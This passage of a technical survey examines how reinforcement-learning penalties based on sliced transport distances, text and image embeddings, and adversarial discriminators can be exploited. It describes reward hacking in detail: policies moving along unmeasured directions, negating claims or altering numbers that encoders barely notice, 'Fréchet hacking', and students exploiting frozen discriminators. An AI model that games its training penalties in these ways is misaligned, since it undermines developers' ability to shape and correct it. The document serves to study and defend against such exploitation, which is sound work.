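Slicing weakens the bias towards collapse but doesn't remove it. Suppose the policy and the reference both produce Gaussian vectors with the same centre, and the code draws eight responses from each. In any number of dimensions, the average estimate is 0.50 for an exact copy of the reference and 1.0 for a policy that always gives the central response. But the estimate is lowest, at 0.44, for a policy with three quarters of the reference's spread.

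### Fixed directions

The sliced distance averaged over every direction is zero only if the two distributions are equal, because the projections onto all lines together determine a distribution (the Cramér–Wold theorem). Projections onto a finite set of lines can be the same for different distributions. Suppose the reference produces the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally often, while the policy produces (0, 1) and (1, 0) equally often. Both models give 0 and 1 equally often along each axis, so code that measures only the two axes returns a distance of zero, even though the distributions differ along the diagonals.

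Tanguy, Flamary and Delon (2023), in *Reconstructing discrete measures from projections. Consequences on the empirical Sliced Wasserstein Distance*, show that more than d random directions are almost surely enough to identify a distribution made up of finitely many points in d dimensions. With d or fewer, infinitely many other distributions are at an empirical sliced distance of zero from it. They call optimisation with fewer than d directions "unsound".

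If an encoder has 768 dimensions and the penalty uses 50 fixed directions, those directions span at most 50 dimensions, so the policy can shift its embeddings any distance in the remaining 718 without increasing the penalty. If the proxy reward rises steadily along a randomly chosen direction in the embedding space, about 93% of that direction's squared length lies in the unmeasured dimensions. A policy that moved only within them would get about 97% as much reward per unit of movement as one that moved along the direction itself, and no value of β would discourage it.

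Adding a 769th direction wouldn't solve this in practice, because some large shifts would still have a distance very close to zero, even though only the reference would have a distance of exactly zero. Even with 3,072 random directions, four times the dimension, a standard result on random matrices implies that the least-measured shift adds only about a quarter as much to the penalty as an average shift of the same length.

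### Redrawn directions

Drawing new directions at every training step ensures that no direction stays unmeasured. In *LeJEPA* (2025), a method for training image encoders, sixteen directions redrawn at each step outperformed a fixed set of thousands. Its penalty, SIGReg, compares projections of the embeddings with a standard Gaussian, using a statistical test instead of a transport distance. The published code seeds its random-number generator with the step number, because a constant seed would produce the same directions every time.

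Even when the directions are redrawn at each step, the sliced distance measures each shift only weakly. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) includes a short proof that the squared projection of a unit vector onto a random direction in d dimensions averages 1/d. In 768 dimensions, moving every response by 1 in the same direction therefore adds about 0.0013 to the squared sliced distance, although the full squared distance is 1. At β = 1, a reward gain of 0.01 would make the move worthwhile. Using more directions makes the estimate steadier but doesn't raise its average. With 50 directions per step, the estimate typically varies by about 20%.

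Multiplying the squared sliced distance by 768 corrects this on average for a pure shift of the mean. For any other change, the rescaled distance can be too low but never too high. To see why, take the cheapest plan in the full space and project each of its moves onto a random direction. The projected moves cost 1/768 as much on average, and sorting may find a still cheaper plan on the line. (This applies to whole distributions, not to small batches.)

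The size of the underestimate depends on how the policy changes. In the next table, the reference is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 768 dimensions, and the policy is a Gaussian that differs from it in one of five ways.

| Change in the policy | Full squared distance | Squared sliced distance × 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shifts by 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No variety in 1 dimension | 1 | 0.001 |
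| No variety in 384 dimensions | 384 | 66 |
| No variety in 384 dimensions, 1.41 times the spread in the others | 450 | 0.5 |
| No variety in any dimension | 768 | 768 |

A random direction mixes all 768 dimensions, so losing the variation in one of them narrows a typical projection by less than 0.1%, and squaring makes that change smaller still. In the fourth row, the extra spread in half the dimensions offsets the lost spread in the other half, so nearly every projection looks the same as before. The rescaled penalty is then about 900 times too low. Raising β to compensate would make the penalty for a simple shift too high by the same factor.

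*Understanding Learning with Sliced-Wasserstein Requires Rethinking Informative Slices* (Tran, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes an approximation that explains the pattern. In high dimensions, most projections look roughly Gaussian, so the sliced distance depends almost entirely on the two means and the total spread. A policy can change a great deal without changing its mean or total spread.

Embeddings of real text may vary mainly in far fewer than 768 dimensions, which would make the underestimate less severe. Tran and colleagues cite estimates below 50 dimensions for common image collections. If only 20 dimensions mattered, the change in the fourth row would have a full squared distance of 11.7 and a rescaled sliced distance of 0.5, which is about 24 times too low.

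Tran and colleagues are more optimistic about slicing. They prove that if both distributions lie in the same k-dimensional subspace, the squared sliced distance is k/d times its value within that subspace. One constant therefore corrects for the irrelevant dimensions, and a developer can absorb it into the learning rate. With 50 projections and a well-chosen learning rate, the ordinary sliced distance matched point clouds and images about as well as more elaborate versions did. For a penalty, β could absorb the constant, but this would only restore the sliced distance within the subspace, which can still be far below the transport distance, as the 20-dimensional example shows. Their experiments also had no reward pulling the samples away from the target.

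### An optimiser that found the gap

Das and Chaudhari report the closest published result to exploitation of a sliced penalty. They took batches of 256 vectors in 64 dimensions, confined each batch to a random 48-dimensional subspace, and moved the vectors by gradient descent to minimise SIGReg. The optimised batches scored lower than all 1,000 control batches drawn from the Gaussian that SIGReg is meant to enforce. When they confined the vectors to 32 dimensions, the statistical test still accepted 90% of the batches as Gaussian.

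Adding directions did not help, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 allowed the test to reject the 48-dimensional batches. Their analysis compares two quantities. Confining the data to r of d dimensions makes the variance of the projections differ from one direction to the next, by an amount equal to

2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))

which is 0.010 here. Sampling n vectors produces a similar variation of about 2/n, or 0.008 for 256 vectors and 0.002 for 1,024. The lost dimensions stand out only when the first number is well above the second, and neither depends on how many directions the code uses.

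Image encoders trained with SIGReg also fell short of its target. In one run with 64-dimensional embeddings, the effective number of dimensions was 22.6 at epoch 40 and about 40 at epoch 200. This is weaker evidence, because the other term in the training objective also pulls the embeddings away from a Gaussian. In the batch experiment, the optimiser could place each vector anywhere, whereas a language model can only reach vectors that some text produces.

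### Searching for the worst direction

*Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distance and its use for GANs* (Deshpande, Hu and colleagues, 2019) replaces the average over directions with the maximum. A unit shift then has a squared distance of 1 in any number of dimensions, if the code finds the direction of the shift.

Deshpande and colleagues first demonstrated this with two Gaussians that differed only in their means. They used gradient descent to move one mean towards the other, with exact projections instead of samples. With random directions, the mean moved very slowly, and it moved even more slowly as the number of dimensions grew. In 768 dimensions, a random direction would show only about 2.9% of the shift on average. A single direction along the line between the means gave fast convergence, but they supplied that direction themselves, so this experiment doesn't test the search for it.

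Their image experiments compared one chosen direction with many random ones. Finding the direction that truly maximizes the distance is hard, so they trained a discriminator to tell real images from generated ones and used the weights of its last layer as the direction. On 256 × 256 pixel images of celebrity faces and bedrooms, they judged the images produced with this one direction to be comparable to or better than those produced with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 random directions. The method also improved word translation for all ten language pairings they tried, by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. However, the comparison there was with another adversarial method that doesn't use slices, so the gain is little evidence about how to choose directions.

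The max-sliced squared distance is exactly 1 for every row of the table above, so a policy that collapsed to a single response would incur the same penalty as one whose mean had shifted by 1. Using the larger of the max-sliced and rescaled sliced distances would correct the second row and keep the last one right, but the fourth row would still be 1 instead of 450.

The search also reintroduces a learned adversary, which can lag behind the policy as a WGAN critic can. Movement at right angles to an outdated direction adds nothing to the penalty, whereas random directions would add, on average, 1/768 of its squared length. For one simple kind of discriminator, Deshpande and colleagues prove that the squared distance along the learned direction is at least the squared distance between the means, but this guarantees nothing when a policy loses variety and its mean does not change.

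A search can also get stuck. Tran and colleagues placed a two-dimensional pattern of points in 100 dimensions and moved a second set of points towards it for 10,000 steps. The final transport distance was 0.0303 with the max-sliced distance, which searches for a single direction, and 0.0004 with 50 random directions. They tuned only the learning rate for each method, so a more careful search might have done better.

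### How many directions recent work uses

Published work has mostly tested how many directions are needed for a result to look good or stop fluctuating. *Flowing Datasets with Wasserstein over Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2025) turned random noise into images of handwritten digits and needed at least 300 directions to make them clear enough. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) uses slices to measure how far generated text is from real text. It multiplies the distance by the square root of the dimension, which is equivalent to multiplying the squared distance by the dimension. Its estimate was stable at about 1,024 directions for 1,280-dimensional vectors, and it used 8,192 directions for 3,584-dimensional vectors.

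They also replaced a growing share of a text sample with copies of one passage. The sliced distance rose sharply, while a common measure of text quality improved from 14.1 to 8.9 (lower is better). This fits the last row of the table, because complete collapse changes every projection. A partial loss of variety would be a harder test. Even a stable estimate can be far below the transport distance.

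Slices can have more than one dimension. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) applies a penalty to the mean and covariance of embeddings within random subspaces redrawn at every step. It proves that the best solution stays the same on average and that wider subspaces capture more of the full penalty. The proof does not cover transport distances, but with those too, wider slices should make it harder for extra spread in one dimension to mask a policy's loss of variety in another.

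Sliced losses are also used in language-model training. *Sliced-Wasserstein Distribution Alignment Loss Improves the Ultra-Low-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) applies one when compressing models to very few bits per weight. The loss pulls the compressed model towards a target, with no proxy reward working against it.

Nobody appears to have shown a language-model policy exploiting directions that a sliced penalty fails to measure. If the penalty uses fixed directions, and fewer of them than the embedding has dimensions, some dimensions are certain to go unmeasured. It is unknown whether a policy can find responses that score higher on the proxy reward and whose embeddings differ from the reference's mainly in those dimensions. If the directions are redrawn, the policy would also have to keep the mean and total spread of its embeddings nearly unchanged, which leaves far fewer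 ways to raise the reward.

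## Distances between embeddings and the differences they ignore

A sliced penalty compares vectors, so the encoder has already discarded information before the vectors are projected. Any distance computed on embeddings has this weakness. If the encoder gives two responses the same vector, moving probability from one to the other doesn't change the estimated distance. That distance is zero whenever the policy's vectors and the reference's vectors have the same distribution, even if their responses are distributed differently. Unlimited samples and an exact solver wouldn't help, because the error is in how the penalty measures the difference between two responses.

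Embedding distances miss some differences entirely. Encoders built on the language model BERT typically process only the first 512 tokens of a text, so a policy could fill the rest of a long response with anything that raises the proxy reward, without penalty. More often, two different texts get slightly different vectors, so the penalty for moving between them is small but not zero, even if one text reverses the meaning of the other.

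### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The best-documented case comes from image generation, where the standard score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Inception-v3 is a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. FID uses the 2,048 numbers that this network computes just before it assigns a category. It fits one Gaussian to these vectors for real images and another for generated images, and compares the two:

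FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + trace(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ is a mean, Σ is a covariance matrix, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is the exact transport distance between the two Gaussians when the transport cost is squared distance. Real features aren't Gaussian, so FID is only a lower bound on the distance between the actual feature distributions. It is unaffected by anything the features leave out, or by differences in the features that don't change their mean or covariance.

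In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) tested how far they could lower FID without improving the images. They used a generator of human faces, which have no ImageNet category. Heatmaps showed that FID depended mostly on regions outside the face, where the Inception network detected seat belts, bow ties and similar objects. They therefore discarded generated images until the network's top categories occurred as often as they did among 50,000 real faces. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70.

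For a stronger test, they drew 250,000 images from the same generator and adjusted each image's sampling weight by gradient descent to minimise FID. They then drew 50,000 images using those weights and measured the distance with four encoders.

| Encoder | Random images | Reweighted images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (trained on ImageNet categories) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 (trained on ImageNet categories) | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
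| SwAV (trained without category labels) | 1.42 | 1.24 | −12.7% |
| CLIP (trained to match images with captions) | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found no clear improvement in the images, although a two-thirds drop in FID should be obvious to the eye. Visible faults were about as common among the images with the largest weights as among those with the smallest. The small change in the CLIP distance doesn't mean that CLIP is insensitive, because in another of their comparisons the distance fell by about 40% and the images visibly improved.

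This experiment reweighted the outputs of a fixed generator. A policy does the same when it shifts probability among responses that its reference could already give, so a language model might exploit an encoder without producing any strange new text.

### Generators trained on the distance

Until recently FID was hard to use in training, because a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images and a training batch has about a thousand. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this by keeping running averages of the mean and covariance and computing gradients only for the current batch. They also measured the results with other encoders and divided each distance by the distance for real validation images, so a ratio of 1 matches real images. The next table gives these ratios for a small one-step generator. None of the runs used DINOv2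 or CLIP in training.

| Encoders used in training | Inception ratio | DINOv2 ratio | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.98 | 10.13 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 7.52 | 21.07 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 4.27 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 4.65 | 9.81 |

Training on Inception alone made the images score closer to the training data under Inception than real photographs do. It improved the ratios only slightly under DINOv2 and CLIP, which were not used in that run, so the lower FID reflected at least some real improvement. Training on SigLIP, a newer encoder, made the Inception ratio worse but produced better-looking objects.

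Yang and colleagues also trained JiT, a generator that normally takes 50 steps to make an image, to do it in one. After training on Inception, the small version had an FID of 0.76 and an average ratio over six encoders of 22.48, compared with 3.71 and 15.65 for the original 50-step version. This shows that FID can put two models in the wrong order. The higher six-encoder average doesn't mean that training made the images worse, since an untrained JiT can barely produce an image in one step. For a larger JiT, one-step training on Inception cut that average from 214.75 to 12.86.

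Tracking a single run gives a clearer sign of exploitation. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the small JiT on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%, which they call "Fréchet hacking". They also froze a one-step generator and optimised a single noise pattern, added to all its images, for FID alone. The pattern left visible artefacts, but FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56.

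A more detailed distance on the same features doesn't seem to help much. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a one-step generator on Inception features in six ways, including a single Gaussian, mixtures of Gaussians and Sinkhorn transport between batches. The six-encoder averages ranged only from 11.32 to 13.05. Yang and colleagues reached 4.20 on the same generator by training on three encoders, so the choice of encoder probably mattered more than the choice of distance, although they also trained for 50 epochs instead of 10.

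None of these experiments included a proxy reward. The generators started far from their target and were trained only to lower the estimated distance. A policy instead starts at its reference, so it would need a reward to move it toward differences that the estimated distance ignores.

### Negation, numbers and names

The usual measure of similarity between two text embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". With the encoder bge-base, this sentence has a similarity of 0.96 to its negation but 0.88 to the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Of nine encoders, eight placed the negation closer than the paraphrase, and one scored the two equally.

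This example is worse than average. Cao also used a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs rated nearly equivalent, the encoders placed the first sentence closer to the second than to its own negation in 77% of cases. For pairs rated roughly equivalent, the negation was closer about half the time.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) objects that such tests confuse meaning with wording, since negating a sentence usually adds one word while paraphrasing replaces many. When the amount of rewording was not matched, reversing a statement moved the embedding less than restating it in all 180 cases. In a factorial experiment, however, reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons, so the claim that encoders are blind to negation is too strong. This sensitivity is of little benefit to a penalty, because nothing stops the policy from reversing a response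 with the smallest edit available.

The effect of that edit may also shrink as the text gets longer. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tested a sentence of about 50 words on grant funding. Adding "very well" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the two versions gave 0.98.

Numbers are at least as easy to change. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 embedding models could retrieve text with the right numerical details. Their average accuracy was 0.54, against 0.50 for guessing, and with four-digit integers they did no better than guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that for 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers followed their spelling more closely than their values. A policy could therefore change a year, a price or a dose with almost no increase in the penalty.

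Embedding distances can also exaggerate harmless differences, such as a change of names. *What is in a name?* (2025) compared a short story with two variants. With one OpenAI encoder, a contradictory story with the same character names had a similarity of 0.826 to the original, while the original story with new names scored 0.755. A penalty based on this encoder would discourage renaming the characters more than contradicting the plot.

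### The penalty for one added "not"

Cao's figures are enough to calculate a penalty. If the code scales every vector to length 1, two texts with cosine similarity s are √(2(1 − s)) apart. Suppose the reference produces the polar-bear sentence 99.8% of the time, and the paraphrase and the negation 0.1% each. The intended distances below are invented to illustrate what a designer might choose if they wanted the transport cost to reflect differences in meaning.

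| Replacement | Cosine similarity | Estimated distance | Intended distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Negation | 0.96 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

Suppose also that the reward model wrongly scores the negation 0.5 higher than the other two sentences. At β = 1, switching to the negation increases the reward by 0.5 and adds an estimated penalty of only 0.28, so the model learns to switch. The intended penalty of 1.0 would have prevented this. The training objective is now 0.72 higher than it would be with the intended penalty, and more accurate transport calculations would not reduce that difference.

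Raising β above 1.77 would stop the switch. At that setting, though, the paraphrase would need a reward advantage of 0.87 to be worth giving, because its penalty is always 1.7 times the negation's. If the transport cost were the squared distance, the paraphrase's penalty would be three times the negation's.

### Optimising against a text encoder

Optimisation can find blind spots that, unlike negation, people would be unlikely to think of testing. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) used gradients to search for texts that are unrelated to a given text but that a model scores as similar to it. They succeeded against models for detecting paraphrases, retrieving documents, suggesting replies and selecting sentences for summaries. Some of the texts also passed a filter meant to catch improbable wording.

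This is early evidence that such collisions exist and that a search can find them. But the search followed the scoring model's gradients, which reinforcement learning can't do, so a policy would have to sample a collision before training could make it more likely.

The nearest test with reinforcement learning used similarity as a reward rather than as a penalty. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. The reward was the cosine similarity between a frozen encoder's embeddings of the model's output and of a reference text. They had trained this encoder to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, so it was insensitive to the choice of language. Without a separate check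 on the script, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe the mixing as reward hacking, but their figures don't fully support this. The one run they report without the language check also rewarded word overlap with the reference text. Its average similarity fell from 0.56 at the start of training to 0.23. A policy that had exploited the encoder should have ended with high similarity, so this run looks more like a training failure. With the check and without the overlap reward, similarity rose to 0.72. Word overlap also improved, although it was no longer part of the reward, which suggests that the translations really got better.

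A statistic computed on embeddings can at least detect gross collapse in a model's output. *Manifold Percolation* (2025) fine-tuned a 1.1-billion-parameter model to write text with positive sentiment. By step 300, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was earning a high reward by repeating words such as "good", and a statistic computed on the embeddings of its text had shifted sharply from its value for the supervised model. This statistic measures the shape of the cloud of embeddings, not a transport distance. Repetition also changes nearly everything about a text, so it is much easier to detect than a reversed claim or an altered number.

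### Features that the policy can change

If the encoder is frozen, a policy can lower the estimated distance only by changing its text. When the embeddings come from the model being trained, each update also changes how the distance is measured.

*ENIGMA* uses features of this second sort. For each response, it averages the last-layer vectors over the tokens and scales the average to length 1. It does this for the trained model and for the same model with its adapters switched off. Adapters are small sets of added weights, and they are the only weights that training changes. The penalty is the Sinkhorn divergence between the two sets of averages, with a weight of 0.01 and no KL term.

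Averaging lets shifts at some positions cancel shifts at others. Suppose a change in the policy's wording moves its average vector in one direction. Training could restore the average by shifting the vectors the other way at positions where the next token is almost certain, since a small shift there hardly affects what the model writes. The penalty would then disappear even though the wording was still changed.

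The comparison may also miss changes in the text the policy generates. If both versions of the model process the same responses, as the description suggests, the divergence measures how differently they represent a given text and doesn't directly compare the policy's responses with those the reference would have generated. A policy that always gave the same response could have a low penalty as long as its average vector for that response stayed close to the reference's.

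Published measurements give some reason for caution, because the transport cost didn't track the change in output across two runs of a 1-billion-parameter model. The runs differed only in the written principles used for training. At step 2,000, the transport cost was 0.064 in one run and 0.036 in the other, but the output had changed much less in the run with the higher cost. Its last-token predictions differed from the reference's by a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) of 0.008, compared with 0.149 for the other run. This is weak evidence, since it comes from only two runs and a single token position.

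The comparison runs left out both the transport term and another term that tied responses to the written principles, so the transport term's own effect is unknown. At a weight of 0.01, a transport cost of 0.064 adds only 0.00064 to the loss. The term may therefore have restrained the policy very little, in which case training also gave the policy little incentive to evade it.

A safer design would pass both models' responses through the frozen reference model and compare the resulting vectors. The policy could then no longer change how the features are computed, though it could still exploit any differences the features don't capture. Systems with a KL penalty already run the reference on the policy's responses, so most of the extra computation would go to generating responses from the reference.

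### Several encoders, with one held out

If the penalty adds up distances from several encoders, a change avoids the penalty only if it affects none of those distances. The image results support this approach. For the small one-step generator, Gao, Zhou and colleagues' ratios imply that training on three encoders reduced the average ratio on those three by 84%, from 15.6 to 2.5. On three encoders not used in training, the average fell by 62%, from 11.8 to 4.5. Most of the improvement carried over to the unused encoders, but the generator had also specialised somewhat in the ones it trained on. People preferred images from generators trained this way to those from the original models.

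The unused encoders reveal this specialisation, so it makes sense to keep at least one out of the penalty and use it only for checking. Encoders with similar training are likely to ignore similar differences. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend checking FID improvements with an encoder that was not trained on ImageNet's categories. ResNet-50 would have been a poor choice, since its distance fell by 37% for images that were hardly any better.

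That is a particular problem for text. All nine of Cao's encoders gave the polar-bear sentence and its negation a similarity of at least 0.93, so even a penalty that combined them would be small for changing one sentence into the other, and a tenth encoder might well give the pair a similarly high score. A model trained to detect whether two sentences contradict each other would be a more independent check.

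Developers can also improve the encoder. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes encoders on sets of three sentences that a language model wrote to contrast different degrees of negation and hedging. Cao instead gives more weight to the embedding dimensions that best separate negations from paraphrases, without retraining the encoder. Both methods can only correct a weakness that somebody has already noticed.

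*AdvFD* adds an encoder that keeps training to increase the distance between real and generated images, so that it can detect differences the frozen encoders miss. With the small JiT, this lowered the average ratio on the held-out encoders from 8.45 to 6.03. It worked only when the code rescaled the new encoder's vectors using the statistics of real images. Without this rescaling, the encoder could increase the distance just by making its vectors longer, and the held-out average rose to 40.54. Adding the same encoder but keeping it frozen made every score worse.

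### A KL term beside the transport term

KL divergence is zero only when the policy and the reference are identical, so it penalizes any difference between them. It doesn't distinguish a paraphrase from a negation, but it penalizes both. In the polar-bear example, neither penalty is strong enough alone, but the two together nearly prevent the error. The next table shows how often the best policy gives the favoured sentence when that sentence's reward is 0.5 higher than the others'.

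| Penalty | Negation wrongly favoured | Paraphrase rightly favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Transport only, β = 1 | 100% | 100% |
| KL only, coefficient 0.05 | 96% | 96% |
| Both | 7% | 0.1% |

The combination also suppresses the paraphrase, and more strongly than it suppresses the negation, because the encoder still puts the paraphrase further away. The KL term limits how much the policy can gain from a blind spot, but it doesn't correct the ranking of the two sentences. It also gives little protection against a misleading response that is already fairly probable under the reference. The collisions that passed Song and colleagues' filter suggest that an encoder's errors aren't confined to improbable text.

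Combining a KL penalty with a transport penalty may make training harder. *ENIGMA* describes many experiments that used both in the same training loop, including some that adjusted the KL coefficient automatically. It reports that the combination made training less stable, and its method leaves out the KL term.

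## Discriminators exploited by language models in distillation

A frozen encoder misses the same differences throughout training, however much the policy exploits them. *AdvFD* dealt with this for images by adding an encoder that keeps learning to find new differences. For language models, the best evidence on this approach comes from distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, which is usually larger. A discriminator learns to tell the two models' responses apart, and its score is the student's reward. The student can exploit the discriminator's errors much as a policy can exploit errors in an estimated transport distance, though the discriminator doesn't estimate one.

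### Frozen and updated discriminators

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) for teachers that provide text but not token probabilities. Their main teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and their students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a single score, D, for a complete response. For each prompt it compares the teacher's response, y_T, with one of the student's, y_S, and training minimises

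−log σ(D(y_T) − D(y_S))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the score gap into a probability. The loss falls as the teacher's response outscores the student's. GRPO then trains the student to raise its own scores. For each prompt it samples eight responses, subtracts their mean score and divides by their standard deviation.

To test whether the discriminator needs updating, Ye and colleagues first fine-tuned a student on the teacher's responses and froze it. They trained a discriminator on the frozen student's responses, froze that too, and resumed training the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's responses averaged 329 tokens on the main test set, which consists of real user prompts from LMSYS. When the discriminator trained alongside the student instead, Ye and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking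 over "thousands of training steps". Their standard schedule has about 2,400 steps, and the first third is a warm-up in which the student doesn't yet train on the discriminator's score.

Even with the updated discriminator, all five GAD students wrote longer responses than the teacher on LMSYS, by 13% to 33%. The 14-billion-parameter student averaged 439 tokens, up from 322 before distillation. For each experiment, Ye and colleagues chose the saved model with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable response lengths, but they didn't say what lengths were acceptable. The published averages therefore leave out any saved models whose response lengths they judged unacceptable.

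Some of the improvement in GPT-4o scores could also come from length, because the instructions asked GPT-4o to rate the level of detail. Human judges preferred GAD's responses in more than half of cases in almost every comparison, so the improvement isn't only due to how GPT-4o scores responses. The contrast between the frozen and updated discriminators is unlikely to come from selecting saved models, because it covers the whole course of training.

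### Why a perfect frozen discriminator can fail

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the score that minimises the discriminator's loss is

D(y) = log(τ(y) / s(y)) + constant

Here τ(y) is the teacher's probability of giving response y, and s(y) is the probability of y under the distribution that supplied the student's responses. The constant depends only on the prompt, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the mean.

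For a frozen discriminator, s describes an old version of the student. The next table uses invented probabilities to show what can go wrong.

| Response | Teacher | Student when the discriminator froze | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Medium answer | 0.29 | 0.3995 | −0.32 |
| Very long answer | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 3.0 |

A student that maximises its average score will always give the very long answer, although the teacher gives it only 1% of the time. This happens even though every score is correct for the student the discriminator was trained on. If the discriminator kept training, the long answer's ideal score would fall below zero as soon as the student gave that answer more than 1% of the time. In the actual run, the discriminator probably also scored responses wrongly when they were much longer than those in its training data, as a frozen reward model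 can. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

A KL penalty could in principle prevent this collapse. If the penalty's reference is the same old student, the best policy has probabilities proportional to

s(y) · (τ(y) / s(y))^(1/β)

At β = 1, this is exactly the teacher's distribution. But Ye et al. and Ma et al. both set β to 0.001, which raises the ratio to the power of 1,000 and again puts almost all the probability on the very long answer. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the effective β, but the scores would have to vary by about a thousand points to bring it near 1.) At this weight, a KL divergence of 100 lowers the reward by only 0.1. If the frozen run used the same setting, its KL penalty was far too weak to stop the exploitation. The penalty probably did little to stabilize the updated runs either, but neither paper reports a run without it, so its effect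 is unknown.

### Forgetting earlier failures

Training the discriminator only on the student's latest responses can also make it forget failures that the student has temporarily stopped producing. Ma and colleagues give the example of a prompt that can lead to a correct answer, a hallucinated one or an unhelpful refusal. If an update shifts the student's mistakes from hallucinations to refusals, the discriminator gets little further training on hallucinations, even though the student may produce them again.

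The invented numbers below show how this affects the ideal score. The last column assumes that half of the student responses come from a pool of earlier ones, of which 50% are correct, 40% hallucinated and 10% refusals.

| Response | Teacher | Latest student | Ideal score, latest responses only | Ideal score, half from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hallucinated | 0.01 | 0.001 | 2.3 | −3.0 |
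| Refusal | 0.01 | 0.499 | −3.9 | −3.4 |

With only the latest responses, the hallucination gets the highest score because the student now hallucinates less often than the teacher. Training would therefore push the student back towards hallucinating, and a large update could overshoot. A real discriminator would also have very little data on such responses, because a hallucination with a probability of 0.001 appears in fewer than one in four batches of 256 comparisons.

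Ma and colleagues therefore draw half of each batch from a pool of 4,096 past comparisons, each with a prompt, a teacher response and a student response. Only the discriminator trains on the pool, and the student still learns from its fresh responses. The batch size doesn't change, so the discriminator needs no extra training computation.

The pool also biases the score, which now compares the teacher with a mixture of current and past students. Even if the student matched the teacher exactly, a pool full of old refusals would give refusals a low score, so training would push the student to refuse less often than the teacher does. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the score more accurate overall if it reduces the variance by more than it adds in squared bias, but they assume this condition rather than measure it. The pool covers only about the 16 most recent steps, out of 748 adversarial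 training steps in total, so the bias should fade once the student stops changing, but the pool also loses any failure that has been absent for longer than that.

Ma and colleagues compared the pool with ordinary GAD on two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using three judge models and four test sets. The pool raised the average score across the test sets by 1.0 to 2.0 points, on a scale where 50 means parity with a reference answer. It scored higher than ordinary GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, but these combinations share prompts and references, so they aren't independent. The scores measure response quality, which exploitation could lower but many other things also affect.

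The discriminator's accuracy is more direct evidence. Before each update, Ma and colleagues measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's response above the student's. A discriminator that couldn't tell the responses apart would have an accuracy of 0.5. Apart from sampling noise, a lower accuracy means that the discriminator is wrong about the student's current responses, ranking them above the teacher's more often than not. A student exploiting an outdated discriminator would produce such dips.

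| Discriminator's training data | Mean accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Measurements below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest responses only | 0.894 | 0.414 | 6 |
| Half from the pool | 0.903 | 0.461 | 1 |

Ma and colleagues call these statistics descriptive because they come from consecutive measurements in one training run per method. Each student also generated its own responses, so the difference could come from the student rather than the discriminator. If each measurement used 256 comparisons, chance would typically shift it by about 0.03, so the dip to 0.461 could easily be noise. The dip to 0.414 would be harder to explain as noise.

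### Nearly equal scores

A discriminator can separate teacher responses from student responses well and still rank the student's responses badly. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, point out that GAD's loss never compares student responses with each other, although those are the only comparisons GRPO uses. They prove that, for a fixed teacher score and average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's responses to a prompt have the same score.

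In about 8.5% of prompt groups in Cui and colleagues' GAD run, the standard deviation of the scores was below 15% of the overall standard deviation, and this share barely changed during training. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a score difference of 0.01 in a nearly flat group can affect the student as much as a difference of 1 elsewhere. A tiny error in the discriminator can therefore determine which response training favours. When Cui and colleagues added 10% noise, the top response stayed on top in only 79.5% of the GAD groups.

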